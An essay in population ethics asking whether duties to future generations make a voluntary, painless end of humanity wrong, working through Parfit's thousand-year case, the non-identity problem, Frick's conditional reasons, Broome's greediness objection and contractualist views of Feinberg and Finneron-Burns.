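# Can Duties Owed to Future Generations Condemn a Future Without Humans?

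## Why a duty to future people may not forbid human extinction

Duties to future generations are duties that people living now may have to those who will live after them. Campaigners and politicians mostly invoke them over climate, debt and natural resources, where everyone assumes that later people will exist. Even in these cases, it is surprisingly hard to explain why future generations have a right to a sustainable world, as *Why should we care if humans die out?* (Sinclair, 2020) points out. Extinction adds a further difficulty because it leaves no later generations. Derek Parfit put this difficulty in its simplest form in an unfinished paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017). He imagines that we find a way to live for a thousand years, but that using it would leave us unable to have children. Everyone uses it, and human history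 ends when the last of these people dies. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether those people would have acted wrongly.

The thousand-year case lacks most of what is terrible about extinction as people usually picture it, because nobody dies early, suffers because of it or acts under compulsion. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, while being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no humans. The two differ much as dying differs from being dead. A nuclear war would be an atrocious way of going extinct, and its victims could object to it as the victims of any massacre could. If something is still wrong in the thousand-year case, it has to do with being extinct, or with choosing to bring that state about.

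### Owing something to someone

One natural objection is that these people owed it to future generations to have children. Philosophers call a duty directed when one person owes it to another in particular. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines such duties as those whose violation wrongs the party to whom they are owed. In de Kenessey's (2019) examples, someone with a life preserver to hand owes it to a drowning swimmer to throw it, and someone who gleefully stamps on a carefully built sand castle has wronged the builder as well as done wrong. According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the person to whom a broken duty was owed has a special standing: she is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and she has the power to forgive.

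Wronging someone means breaking a duty owed to that person. An act might also be wrong without wronging anyone. Some people would think this of burning a great painting that nobody was ever going to see again. "We owe it to future generations" sounds like a claim about a directed duty, one owed to someone. But no generation comes after the thousand-year people, so nobody will ever be in the position of the child with the ruined sand castle.

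Considering harm leads to much the same conclusion. A person-affecting view holds that an act matters morally because of its effect on particular people. Parfit's slogan for this was "what is bad must be bad for someone". In the strongest version he discusses, an outcome can be worse than another, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for somebody. A history that stops with the thousand-year people is then no worse than one that continues, because it is worse for nobody. Parfit thought this view deeply mistaken, though he conceded that it is not obviously so. One way to resist it is to appeal to an impersonal reason, which comes from the value of an outcome or a thing rather than from anyone's interests or claims. Someone who would regret a universe without music, even if nobody missed it, has such a reason in mind.

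### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views have trouble with any choice that affects who will exist, not only with extinction. Parfit compares two women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will have a disease that kills at forty unless she takes a painless treatment, in which case the child will live to eighty. If she refuses, she clearly wrongs her child, because refusing is much worse for the child. Clare is not yet pregnant. Any child she conceives now would have the same disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a child who lives to eighty. Most people think that Clare ought to wait. If she doesn't, her child will still have a life well worth living, and that child could not have lived longer if Clare had waited, because she would have had a different child.

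That last step rests on a modest claim about conception. Each person grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm cell. Parfit (1984) therefore argues in *The Non-Identity Problem* that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the "precariousness" of existence, a term borrowed from the philosopher Gregory Kavka.

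The same holds for whole societies. A new energy or economic policy changes the details of people's lives, including whom they marry and when they conceive. These effects spread until, Parfit supposes, after a century or two, no one alive would have existed under the other policy. Few people today, for example, could claim that they would exist if railways and cars had never been invented. In Parfit's best-known case, a community decides to use up certain resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been with conservation, then much worse for many centuries. Yet the people who live in those later centuries owe their existence to the decision. The non-identity problem is that a choice can seem to harm future people who would not have existed had we chosen otherwise.

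The problem is easy to overlook because "Clare's child" can mean whichever child she ends up having. In that sense, her child would be better off if she waited, but "better for her child" can describe either a benefit to one child or the arrival of a different child. Parfit illustrates the ambiguity with a general who always makes his the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, and only the first takes military skill.

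Suppose Ada is alive and controls a stock of resources. Bea and Cora are possible people, meaning that whether each of them ever exists depends on what Ada chooses. Ada can save most of the stock, which takes work and delays her having a child, and that child will be Bea. She can run the stock down and have a child straight away, who will be Cora. Or she can have no child and spend everything on herself. A number gives each person's welfare over a whole lifetime. Any number above zero means a life worth living, and Ω means that the person never exists.

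| Option | Ada | Bea | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 5 | 8 | Ω |
| Deplete | 6 | Ω | 4 |
| No Children | 7 | Ω | Ω |

Written as rows, Conserve is (5, 8, Ω), Deplete is (6, Ω, 4) and No Children is (7, Ω, Ω), where Ω means that the person never exists. Zero would instead be the welfare of someone whose life was neither good nor bad for her, and writing it in Bea's column would imply that Bea loses 8 when Ada depletes. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that some philosophers treat never existing as equal in value to a neutral life. Using Ω leaves open whether they are right.

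Suppose Ada's only options are the first two rows, Conserve and Deplete, and she chooses Deplete. Ada gains, because she has 6 instead of 5. Cora has 4, which is a life worth living, and she would not have existed if Ada had conserved, so Ada has not made her worse off. Bea does not exist, so she has no life that could go worse. Nobody is worse off than she would have been under Conserve. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for someone, Ada has done nothing wrong, even though, for one extra unit of her own, she had a child with a life at 4 instead of a child with a life at 8.

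Parfit discusses a nearly identical table, measured in years. Either Jack lives to 70 and Jane to 80, or Jack lives to 71 and Sally to 60. Parfit thinks the first outcome is better, because one more year for Jack does less good than the twenty years by which Jane's life would be longer than Sally's. But he adds that if Jack is already seventy and about to die, we may plausibly believe that we ought to give him the year, even though that outcome is worse. So deciding which row of Ada's table is best would not by itself settle what she ought to do.

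### Why No Children is harder

Adding the third row, No Children, changes who counts as worse off. Ada gets 6 under Deplete but could have had 7 under No Children, so Deplete is worse for somebody after all, though Ada can choose to accept that loss. Bea and Cora each exist in only one row, so we can't compare how either would have fared in another. The ranking therefore depends only on Ada's column, which puts No Children first, Deplete second and Conserve last. On a strict person-affecting comparison, there is no objection to ending the line, and Ada's small loss counts against continuing it.

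A third option can have a stranger effect when several people exist in more than one outcome. In another of Parfit's cases, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80 in outcome A, Harry lives to 60 and Tom to 80 in B, and Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80 in C. In each outcome, the third man never exists. A is worse than B for Tom, B is worse than C for Harry, and C is worse than A for Dick, so the comparisons run in a circle. Parfit considered a reply, inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, that Tom has a justified complaint against A if only A and B are possible, but that nobody has a justified complaint against any of the three if C is possible too. Parfit denied that the goodness of an outcome can depend in this way on what else we could bring about, though he allowed that the rightness of an act might. Ada's table contains no circle, because only she exists in more than one row.

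Under Deplete, Cora at least exists. She cannot say that Ada made her worse off, but people can be wronged without being made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated Smith's right against discrimination. Cora might likewise complain that Ada violated some right of hers, or gave her a start in life below a decent minimum. Philosophers dispute whether such complaints succeed, but Cora can make one, and she can accept or reject Ada's apology. Under No Children, nobody exists to complain or to respond to an apology, and on the ordinary understanding of rights, neither Bea nor Cora ever has a right that Ada could violate.

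An impersonal principle that can account for Deplete may also fail to apply to No Children. Parfit suggested early on, in a principle he labelled Q, that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Conserve and Deplete each contain two people, and Cora fares much worse than Bea, so Q can explain what is wrong with depleting. No Children contains only one person, so Q does not apply. The simplest measures of overall value also disagree about No Children. It ranks last by total (13 for Conserve, 10 for Deplete and 7 for No Children) but first by average per person (6.5, 5 and 7).

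The thousand-year case is the bottom row of the table on a larger scale. The argument that nobody in it acts wrongly starts from what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act cannot be wrong unless there is, or will be, someone whom it wrongs. The people alive at the time all chose the long lives and are better off for them, and no one comes later. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard write that on certain plausible views a unanimous decision to end humanity would not be wrong, "since there is no one whom this act would wrong".

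Parfit granted that the No Complainants Claim has psychological and moral force. It fits well with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon does not count impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle, so any objection must rest on what some individual stands to lose. On a narrow version of this theory, as Parfit describes it, "we can't owe anything to people who never exist". Parfit answered that these claims do not cover the whole of morality. He said he would return to the No Complainants Claim, but the draft breaks off before he replies to it in full.

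The question has become practical. The idea of letting AI systems succeed humanity has gradually gained momentum, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If people one day willingly handed the world over to AIs and had no more children, they would have consented, and no later humans would exist to complain, just as in Parfit's case.

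Philosophers disagree about which premise to give up, and some would keep them all. Those who keep them all hold that we have duties to future people only if such people will exist, and that extinction wrongs at most those who live through it. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualism does not rule out claims on behalf of people like Bea and Cora, even in the row where neither exists. Kaczmarek and Beard also say that extinction would wrong the forebears who made sacrifices for posterity, and other philosophers say it would wrong people now alive. Still others reject the No Complainants Claim. They hold that ending humanity would be wrong without wronging anyone, either because of all the good lives that would never be lived or because humanity has final value, which is value for its own sake, apart from its use to anyone.

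## Duties that hold only if there will be future people

Duties to future generations may be conditional, so that we owe a great deal to later people if there are any but do nothing wrong by having none. In the same way, a host must feed whoever comes to dinner but need not invite anyone. Most answers to the non-identity problem make these duties conditional in this way, whether or not their defenders intended it. They give Ada a reason not to choose Deplete but no reason to avoid No Children.

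### Four objections to Deplete

Parfit's same-number principle, Q, implies that Conserve is better than Deplete, but not that Cora has a grievance. Parfit thought that someone in her position could agree that it would have been better if her mother had waited and had a different child, and still have no reason to regret her own existence. He restricted Q to outcomes with the same number of people because it is implied by several principles that disagree about how many people there should be. He gave the name Theory X to the theory that would settle this disagreement, but did not claim to have found it. Someone who accepts Q is therefore not committed to any position on No Children.

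James Woodward and Lukas Meyer look instead for a complaint that Cora herself could make. Woodward, who devised the case of the airline that refuses Smith a ticket, bases this complaint on Cora's rights. Meyer argues that an act can harm a person by leaving her below a threshold of decent welfare, even if she would never have existed otherwise. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, also defend the intuition that Ada wrongs Cora. They argue that the only theories that can't account for it are those on which all reasons are reasons to bring about the best state of affairs.

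Whether Cora has a threshold complaint depends on where the threshold lies. If a decent life starts at 5, Deplete leaves her below it. If it starts at 3, she has no such complaint, although Bea would have had twice as much. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Johann Frick, 2014) raises a further difficulty for any attempt to find a victim in such cases. Suppose that Ada cannot conserve, and Cora is the only child she could have. If having Cora at 4 wrongs Cora when Bea was possible, it presumably wrongs her here too, yet most people see nothing wrong with having a moderately happy child. Under No Children, nobody falls below any threshold. If the threshold is 5 and Ada cannot conserve, No Children is the only option in which she wrongs nobody.

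Another approach is to say that Ada owes something to her child, whoever that turns out to be. Caspar Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, distinguishes what is better for a particular person from what is better in a more general sense. In the general sense, "Ada's child" has 8 under Conserve and 4 under Deplete, so Deplete is worse for her child. Parfit considered a similar idea in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* but later objected that such a claim appeals to a new principle, which needs its own defence.

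A defence might start from the duties that come with roles. A head teacher owes something to next year's pupils before anyone knows who they will be, and she fails them if she lets the classrooms fall into ruin. But if the school closes for good and every child in the area has a place elsewhere, the school will have no pupils next year, and she has failed no one. Similarly, under No Children, nobody is Ada's child.

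Rahul Kumar reaches a similar result within Scanlon's contractualism. He holds that moral principles have to be justifiable to types of person, such as children or strangers, rather than to particular individuals. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, explains that on this approach an agent wrongs a future person by treating her according to a principle that someone of her type could reject. Cora can then complain that Ada treated her as no parent may treat a child, even though Ada would otherwise have had Bea. But as Katz describes the approach, types matter only for working out what is permissible, and the victim of a violation is always a particular person. If a type has no members, there is no victim, so the approach does not condemn No Children either, unless we follow Beard and Kaczmarek in allowing claims on behalf of people who never exist.

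### Frick's conditional reasons

These answers fail to condemn No Children because it contains no future people for them to apply to, but that does not explain why ending the line should be permissible. Frick's explanation starts from the procreation asymmetry, the judgement that the misery a life would contain is a strong moral reason not to create it, while its happiness is no moral reason to create it. The philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed this asymmetry in 1967, but it is unclear how many people accept it. In an experiment by Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of participants said there is a reason to create someone just because her life would be happy, though Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors invalidate the study.

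Frick and Hare both reject the view that only actual people count, which Hare calls moral actualism. The view seems to explain the asymmetry, because a miserable child we create does suffer, while a happy child we don't create is not there to miss anything. But Frick considers a choice between creating J, who would suffer in agony for 25 years, and creating K, who would suffer for 50. If we create J, only J's interests count, so we should have created K. If we create K, we should have created J. The view therefore implies that whatever we do is wrong and the alternative would have been right, although creating J is clearly the lesser evil. It does not help with Deplete either, because Bea never becomes actual and Cora's life is good.

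Frick thinks views of this kind go wrong because they restrict whose welfare counts but keep the mistaken assumption that welfare is something to promote, so that we have reason to bring as much of it as possible into the world. On that assumption, creating a happy person and making an existing person happier are just two ways of promoting welfare. Few other values work like this. Justice, for example, matters a great deal, but nobody thinks we should create extra people so that they can treat one another justly.

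Frick's main comparison is with promising. Someone who will be unable to walk her neighbour's dog tomorrow has a reason not to promise to do it, but the mere fact that she would keep a promise gives her no reason to make one. The reason to keep a promise comes from the claim it gives the neighbour, who has no such claim without it. Frick argues that our reasons to benefit people are similarly conditional on their existence.

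His argument for this runs as follows:

1. It matters that people fare well only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which rests on properties of hers, such as the capacity to have reasons and choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if Bea never exists, it is true that she is not happy, but this is of no moral concern.
5. If there were a reason to create Bea just because she would be happy, failing to act on it would be a matter of moral concern.
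6. So there is no such reason.

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, directly challenges this argument. Frick accepts that we can have a reason to avoid an outcome because of what someone would suffer in it, even if avoiding it means she never exists. The post argues that, by the same logic, we can have a reason to favour an outcome because of how well someone would fare in it. Frick's first four steps seem to show only that an outcome without Bea contains nothing to deplore for her sake. They leave open whether an outcome with Bea contains something to welcome. The dispute therefore depends on the fifth step, and on whether failing to act on a reason must leave somebody to be concerned about.

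Frick also has to explain how there can be a reason against creating a miserable child who does not yet exist. He appeals to standards that apply only in outcomes where something gives rise to them. A climber on Everest needs a working oxygen mask, but someone who stays in the lowlands does not. Lacking a mask is a reason not to climb, but owning one is not a reason to climb. A person's welfare is likewise a standard that applies only if she exists. We have reason to avoid outcomes in which the standard applies and we fail to meet it, but no reason to seek outcomes in which it applies and we meet it.

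Ada has a moral reason to make this conditional true: if she creates a child, she gives that child a life worth living. She can do this by giving a child such a life or by not creating a child. Frick adapts two rules from Patricia Greenspan to get from this conditional to reasons for particular acts. Once Ada has a child and can no longer change that, she has a reason to make the child's life worth living. If any child she created would unavoidably be miserable, she has a reason not to create one. If she has no child but could have a happy one, neither rule gives her a reason to have one. It matters that Ada's reason covers the whole conditional, because a reason she acquired only on having a child would come too late to count against creating a miserable one.

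To condemn Deplete, Frick adds what he calls the Selection Requirement. If Ada is going to create someone, she has a reason to create the child who would have the better life. This reason is contrastive, which means it favours one option over another but does not favour either over doing neither. Similarly, if a person can make one friend a promise that she will keep only in part, or make another friend the same kind of promise and keep it completely, she has a reason to prefer the second, but she need not promise anything to anyone. In Ada's table, the contrastive reason favours Bea's 8 over Cora's 4 and presumably outweighs the single unit that Ada would lose by conserving, but it does not count for or against No Children.

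Frick (2020) later published this argument in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, which drew several replies. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise it in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts. Aaron (2022) is harsher, arguing that the supposed parallels with promising and justice do not hold, and that acting for people's sake does not rule out a reason to create happy people.

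### The intuition of neutrality

The procreation asymmetry is about reasons. Its counterpart about value is the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick holds that whether one outcome is better than another depends on what we have reason to bring about, so if there is no reason to create a happy person for her own sake, her existence does not in itself improve the world.

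John Broome spent almost fifteen years arguing against the intuition and admits that he still feels it strongly. He points out how much we rely on it. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves have children and grandchildren, whose combined welfare far exceeds that of the people saved. Nobody includes those descendants when working out what safer roads are worth.

"Neutral" cannot mean that adding a person is exactly as good as adding nobody. If adding a child at wellbeing level 1 and adding the same child at level 4 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other, but the child is clearly better off at level 4. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that adding someone makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. Broome's greediness objection relies on this looser relation. Frick (2017) discusses and replies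 to the objection in *On the survival of humanity*. The objection's example involves four people, whom we can call Pat, Quinn, Rose and Sam.

| Outcome | Pat | Quinn | Rose | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | Ω |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The objection needs only A = (3, 2, 5, Ω), B = (3, 2, 5, 1) and C = (3, 2, 4, 4). B is A with Sam added at 1, so by the intuition of neutrality B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Sam gains 3 while Rose loses only 1, and welfare is more evenly spread. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which neutrality rules out. So C is not worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Rose is worse off, which is bad, and Sam exists, which is neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad. Broome calls neutrality greedy because Sam's supposedly neutral existence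 has cancelled out Rose's loss. On a larger scale, a disaster that injured many people and also changed the size of later generations might be no worse than no disaster.

Frick's reply uses D = (3, 4, 4, 2), which is C with Quinn's and Sam's levels swapped. If we are impartial, it doesn't matter which of them has 4 and which has 2, so C and D are equally good. Surely D is not worse than A, because Quinn gains 2, Rose loses 1 and Sam is a neutral addition. Impartiality therefore leads to the conclusion that C is not worse than A either, which was supposed to count against neutrality.

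It would also be a mistake to say that neutral additions never cancel anything. We would then have to judge each outcome by the welfare of Pat, Quinn and Rose, who exist in all of them. Their total is 10 in A, 9 in C and 11 in D. D would therefore be better than A, and A better than C, even though C and D contain the same four people and differ only in who has which level of welfare.

The reply depends on Quinn, who starts out badly off and can change places with Sam. If we remove Pat and Quinn, the outcomes become (5, Ω), (5, 1) and (4, 4). Broome's argument still works, but swapping two people who both have 4 changes nothing. The larger example still refutes the rule that a loss plus a neutral addition is always a change for the worse, and the objection relies on that rule. Broome can answer that the puzzle doesn't arise if we count Sam's welfare like everyone else's, which is why he gives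 up neutrality altogether.

A strict person-affecting comparison put No Children above Conserve, because Ada has 7 in the first and 5 in the second. Greediness undoes that ranking. By neutrality, a hypothetical outcome in which Ada has 7 and Bea has 1 is not worse than No Children. Conserve is better than this outcome, since Bea gains 7 and Ada loses only 2, so Conserve is not worse than No Children. On this view, having no successors is neither better nor worse than conserving.

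### Is it safest to have no successors?

A person who never makes a promise will never break one. If our duties to future people are conditional in the same way, the surest way to avoid wronging any of them is to have no successors. Conditional duties may therefore count in favour of extinction rather than merely permit it.

One version of the worry is that every life contains some suffering, which counts against creating it. If its pleasures don't count in favour of creating it, we seem to have reason, on balance, not to have any child. Frick compares a professional tennis player who has a reason to avoid losing a match but no reason to play just in order to win. The player will certainly lose some points, but that is no reason to stay at home if he is sure to win the match. Likewise, the good things in a life can cancel the bad things without being a reason to create it. Jeff McMahan found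 it "strikingly ad hoc" to let good things cancel bad ones in a possible life while denying that they give us a reason to create it. Frick answers that his account of conditional reasons independently explains the difference.

Seana Shiffrin argues that procreation is morally troubling even if the child is better off overall, because it imposes harms on someone who never agreed to them. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to the people of a neighbouring island, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man ends up much richer and better off on balance, but treating him this way still seems wrong. Frick replies that the islanders could have given or refused consent, whereas nobody can consent to being created. He also distinguishes imposing a harm from exposing someone to the possibility of harm. Parents who send a child to school expose her to possible bullying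 and humiliation, but we don't usually think that they wrong her.

A harder problem is that some future lives may not be worth living. Frick imagines that one sperm cell in a thousand would produce a child with a wretched life. The parents of such a child cannot tell her that she had a 999 in 1,000 chance of a good life, because the other 999 cells would have produced different children. Frick discounts her complaint by how unlikely it was that she would exist and suffer, and weighs it against the burden that a moral ban on having children would place on people who want them. He concludes that having children is permissible.

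This reply fits ordinary parents better than the people in Parfit's thousand-year case. They have all chosen long lives over having children, so a rule against procreation would burden them very little. If they continued the species for many generations, some wretched lives would almost certainly result, and on Frick's view the happiness of everyone else would be no moral reason to continue. His duties of welfare, taken alone, therefore seem to give these people a slight reason not to continue. A defender could respond that almost any other reason for continuing would outweigh the discounted complaints, but would still have to say what that reason is. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on a separate argument that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that we should not have children.

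A related problem arises for theories that explain the asymmetry by telling us to avoid harm. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discuss a case from Jacob Ross with three options:

| Option | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ω |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −2000 | 1000 |

Suppose we must minimise total harm, measured by how far people fall short of the best they could have had. Option 1 harms Anne by 9. Option 2 harms Bob by 990, because he could have had 1000. Option 3 harms Anne by 2010. We would have to choose Option 1, in which Bob never exists, although Option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. The mere possibility of an even better life for Bob would be a reason not to create him. On this measure, every improvement we could have made to our descendants' lives but didn't would count in favour of having no descendants.

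Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have each proposed a theory that avoids this result by limiting which objections are reasonable. On McDermott's theory, Bob cannot reasonably object to Option 2, because the only option that is better for him does more harm overall. But Campbell and Kaczmarek show that when the options are (−9, Ω), (1, 1) and (−10, 1000), both theories wrongly permit creating one person with a miserable life at −9 when we could instead have created her and someone else with good lives at 1. They also prove that any theory on which harmless acts are always permissible in cases like these must have a worse version of the problem about Bob, permit creating only miserable people when we could create only happy ones, permit unlimited harm, or imply that in some situations every option is wrong. Thornley raises related difficulties for Horton's theory.

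Frick's contrastive reasons are meant to avoid the original problem. If we are going to create Bob, we have a reason to give him 1000 rather than 10, but that reason does not count against creating him. The difficulty lies in how Frick justifies the Selection Requirement. He argues that we should want each person who exists to have the best life possible, and that creating the happier child brings the world closer to what we would ideally want. By that measure, a world without children comes closest of all, because no child in it has a life that falls short of the best possible. Frick can avoid this conclusion by insisting that the comparison applies only once we have decided to create someone. The duty to choose Bea over Cora then neither favours extinction nor opposes it. Frick himself thinks we have weighty reasons to keep humanity going, and he bases them on the final value of humanity.

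## The view that extinction wrongs only those who live through it

Frick looks outside our duties of welfare for a reason to keep humanity going, but Narveson did not think there was a moral reason to find. Narveson (1967) ends *Utilitarianism and New Generations* by asking whether the existence of a human race has any moral point as such, and answers that it has none on utilitarian grounds. We may well prefer a universe with people in it, but he regards this as a matter of taste. Much later, he still thought that people should by and large have children or not as it suits them, so long as they can afford them.

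### Narveson and Feinberg on ending the species

Narveson starts from the principle that whenever someone has a duty, we must be able to say on whose account she has it. He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks that the birth of a happy child raises the general happiness only in this sense. The child isn't happier than she was before, and neither is anyone else, except through any effects she has on them, which he considers separately.

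He then puts the point in logical terms, anticipating Frick's conditional account of the procreation asymmetry by nearly fifty years. A duty to make one's children happy has the same form as a rule that dog owners must keep their dogs on leads, which people without dogs can't break. Ada therefore fails nobody by having no child, though if she had a child who was bound to be miserable, she would fail that child.

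However, this logic does not rule out a different form of duty, to ensure that there are some happy people. People could break that duty by having no children. Narveson can exclude it only by appealing to his principle that every duty is on someone's account, which his opponents deny.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, reaches a similar conclusion about the end of the species, even though he sets out to defend the rights of future people. He argues that only beings who have, or can have, interests can have rights. We don't know who will be alive in five hundred years, but we know that they will need fertile soil and fresh air. Similarly, we must not throw bombs at shadowy human figures in the distance just because we can't tell who they are. Feinberg adds that future people's rights are contingent on their coming into existence. He compares these rights to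 an unborn child's legal right to property, which lapses if the child dies before birth.

Feinberg then imagines that everyone alive agrees never to have children again, perhaps because they have all converted to an ascetic religion. Nobody could complain on behalf of later generations, because those generations "will never come into existence to be wronged". He calls such an end "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but is inclined to conclude that it "would violate no one's rights". He allows that a right to come into existence may have some ground he has not thought of.

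The agreement could still be impermissible, because Feinberg accepts that people can have duties that they owe to nobody. Someone may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, even though the building has no interests and she owes it nothing. His text leaves open whether the people who made the agreement would break such a duty. He asserts only that they would not violate the rights of the people they chose not to create.

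### Four reasons against extinction

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns develops the case within Scanlon's contractualism. To find out whether an act is wrong, contractualists consider a principle that would permit it. They compare the burdens people in various positions would bear if others were free to act on that principle with the burdens of forbidding the act. If someone's objection to permitting the act is stronger than anyone's objection to forbidding it, that person can reasonably reject the principle, and the act is wrong. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. Not everyone has to object, so the fact that some people would be glad to see humanity end doesn't weaken the complaints of those who would suffer.

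Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. It would end rational life and civilisation.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would cause them psychological trauma.

She argues that only pain, death and trauma can be grounds for rejecting a principle. These burden particular people, who can object to them on their own behalf.

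The end of civilisation burdens no one once nobody is left to miss it. In an earlier version of the argument, *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) admits that she struggles to see why this loss would count against extinction. She can understand it only as an impersonal reason, and Scanlon's test excludes impersonal reasons. If people now alive would despair at the thought that science and music will end with them, their despair does count, but as a psychological harm to them.

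An objection to the loss of future lives could be that the world would contain less value, which is again an impersonal reason. It could also be a complaint on behalf of the people who would have lived, but that would require possible people to have what Finneron-Burns calls a standpoint, a position from which someone is owed a justification. She gives two arguments that they don't have one.

In one argument, Finneron-Burns holds that we wrong a person by failing to take her interests into account. To assess a principle that permits us not to create someone, we ask who would bear a burden if we followed it. The person we didn't create would bear none, because she would never exist. Therefore, only people who did, do or will exist can be wronged.

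Her other argument draws on the philosopher Rivka Weinberg. On this view, existence is a condition of having interests, not one of a person's interests. A person can be disadvantaged only if something sets back their interests, so never existing can't disadvantage anyone.

The view depends more on its argument about burdens. If parents follow a principle that permits them to create a miserable child, that child has a standpoint from which to complain, even if existence is not an interest, because she will exist and bear the burden. Finneron-Burns therefore thinks it wrong to create a child knowing that her life will be very bad, if avoiding this would burden the parents only slightly or moderately. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people also have an interest in receiving benefits, which they think gives the never-born a claim. The dead are also among those who "did" exist, though *Human Extinction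 and Moral Worthwhileness* (Finneron-Burns 2021) criticises Kaczmarek and Beard's argument that extinction would wrong the dead.

### What the last generations could object to

On Finneron-Burns's view, people not yet born can also object to extinction, provided that they will in fact exist. She gives actual people, whether present or future, priority over merely possible people. By "current people", she means whoever is alive when extinction, or a step towards it, takes place. Someone who will be born three centuries from now has the same standing as anyone alive today, so the last generations can be wronged too.

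Nuclear war is the simplest case. Its victims would die early and often in agony, and they could reject any principle that allowed it. Their complaint does not depend on extinction, because each of the dead would have the same complaint if the war left a few thousand survivors.

Finneron-Burns thinks that people could reject a principle allowing forced sterilisation, even though it kills nobody and might be painless, because it would take away their control over their own bodies and leave many of them in despair. But she would allow a limit on the number of children per family if the population were at risk of growing so large that people could lead only very poor lives, because she thinks being denied a first child is a much greater burden than being denied another. A policy that ended humanity would deny a first child to everyone who did not already have one.

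Suppose instead that someone sterilises everyone secretly and painlessly. Finneron-Burns argues that this would still disrespect the people affected, because a person can have grounds to reject a principle without knowing that anyone has acted on it. This seems right, but it means that pain, death and trauma can't be the only relevant objections, since people who never discover the sterilisation suffer no trauma from it. They can object that someone else made a decision about their bodies that was theirs to make. Finneron-Burns includes such rights violations in her discussion of psychological harm, but they are a separate kind of objection that doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

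A natural disaster is different, because an asteroid is not an agent and can't do wrong. But Finneron-Burns adds that people could act wrongly by failing to prevent an impact that would cause others pain or premature death. Suppose an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in three hundred years, and we could deflect it cheaply now but nobody could later. If we do nothing, it will kill people who are not alive yet but will be by then. They could reject a principle that let us ignore the asteroid to avoid a small expense.

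The non-identity problem seems to threaten this conclusion, because the victims might exist only because we failed to act. Finneron-Burns answers a similar point about overpopulation by arguing that we can't justify a principle to future people on the ground that it will cause them in particular to exist. When we decide, we don't know who they will be, so their existence can't be our reason. One could object that even if we can't name the person who will die, we know she will probably owe her existence to our inaction, but that hardly seems to excuse us from saving her when doing so would take little sacrifice.

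On this view, the duty is to prevent people from being killed, not to keep humanity going. If everyone freely stopped having children and the last person died peacefully the year before the asteroid hit, it would kill nobody, so nobody could complain that we had failed to deflect it.

The last generation may also suffer from a choice its parents made. Imagine a medicine that is harmless to everyone who takes it but leaves all their children infertile. The parents lose nothing, and the children may live long and healthy lives. But many of them will want families of their own, and they could complain that their parents deprived them of the chance.

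Gheaus (2016) explains in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* why such a complaint might extend beyond one generation. She argues that each child has a right to adequate prospects in life. For those who could become adequate parents, these prospects include the resources to raise children justly. Raising children justly includes giving them the resources to raise children of their own, and so on without end. Adults therefore owe living children a world that can support an indefinite series of generations. Because this duty is owed to living children rather than to distant generations, it doesn't matter that the existence and identity of those generations depend on what we do.

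Gheaus has in mind a generation that uses up natural resources, but her reasoning seems to apply equally to infertility. It depends on a right to parent, which she concedes is disputable. Even if we accept this right, it protects only the opportunity to parent, so parents violate it if they leave their children unable to raise families, but a generation that has the opportunity and freely turns it down does not.

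### Unanimous extinction

Finneron-Burns concludes that if everyone freely agreed to end humanity in a way that violated no one's rights or autonomy, probably nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. She finds it hard to imagine a real policy that would meet these conditions.

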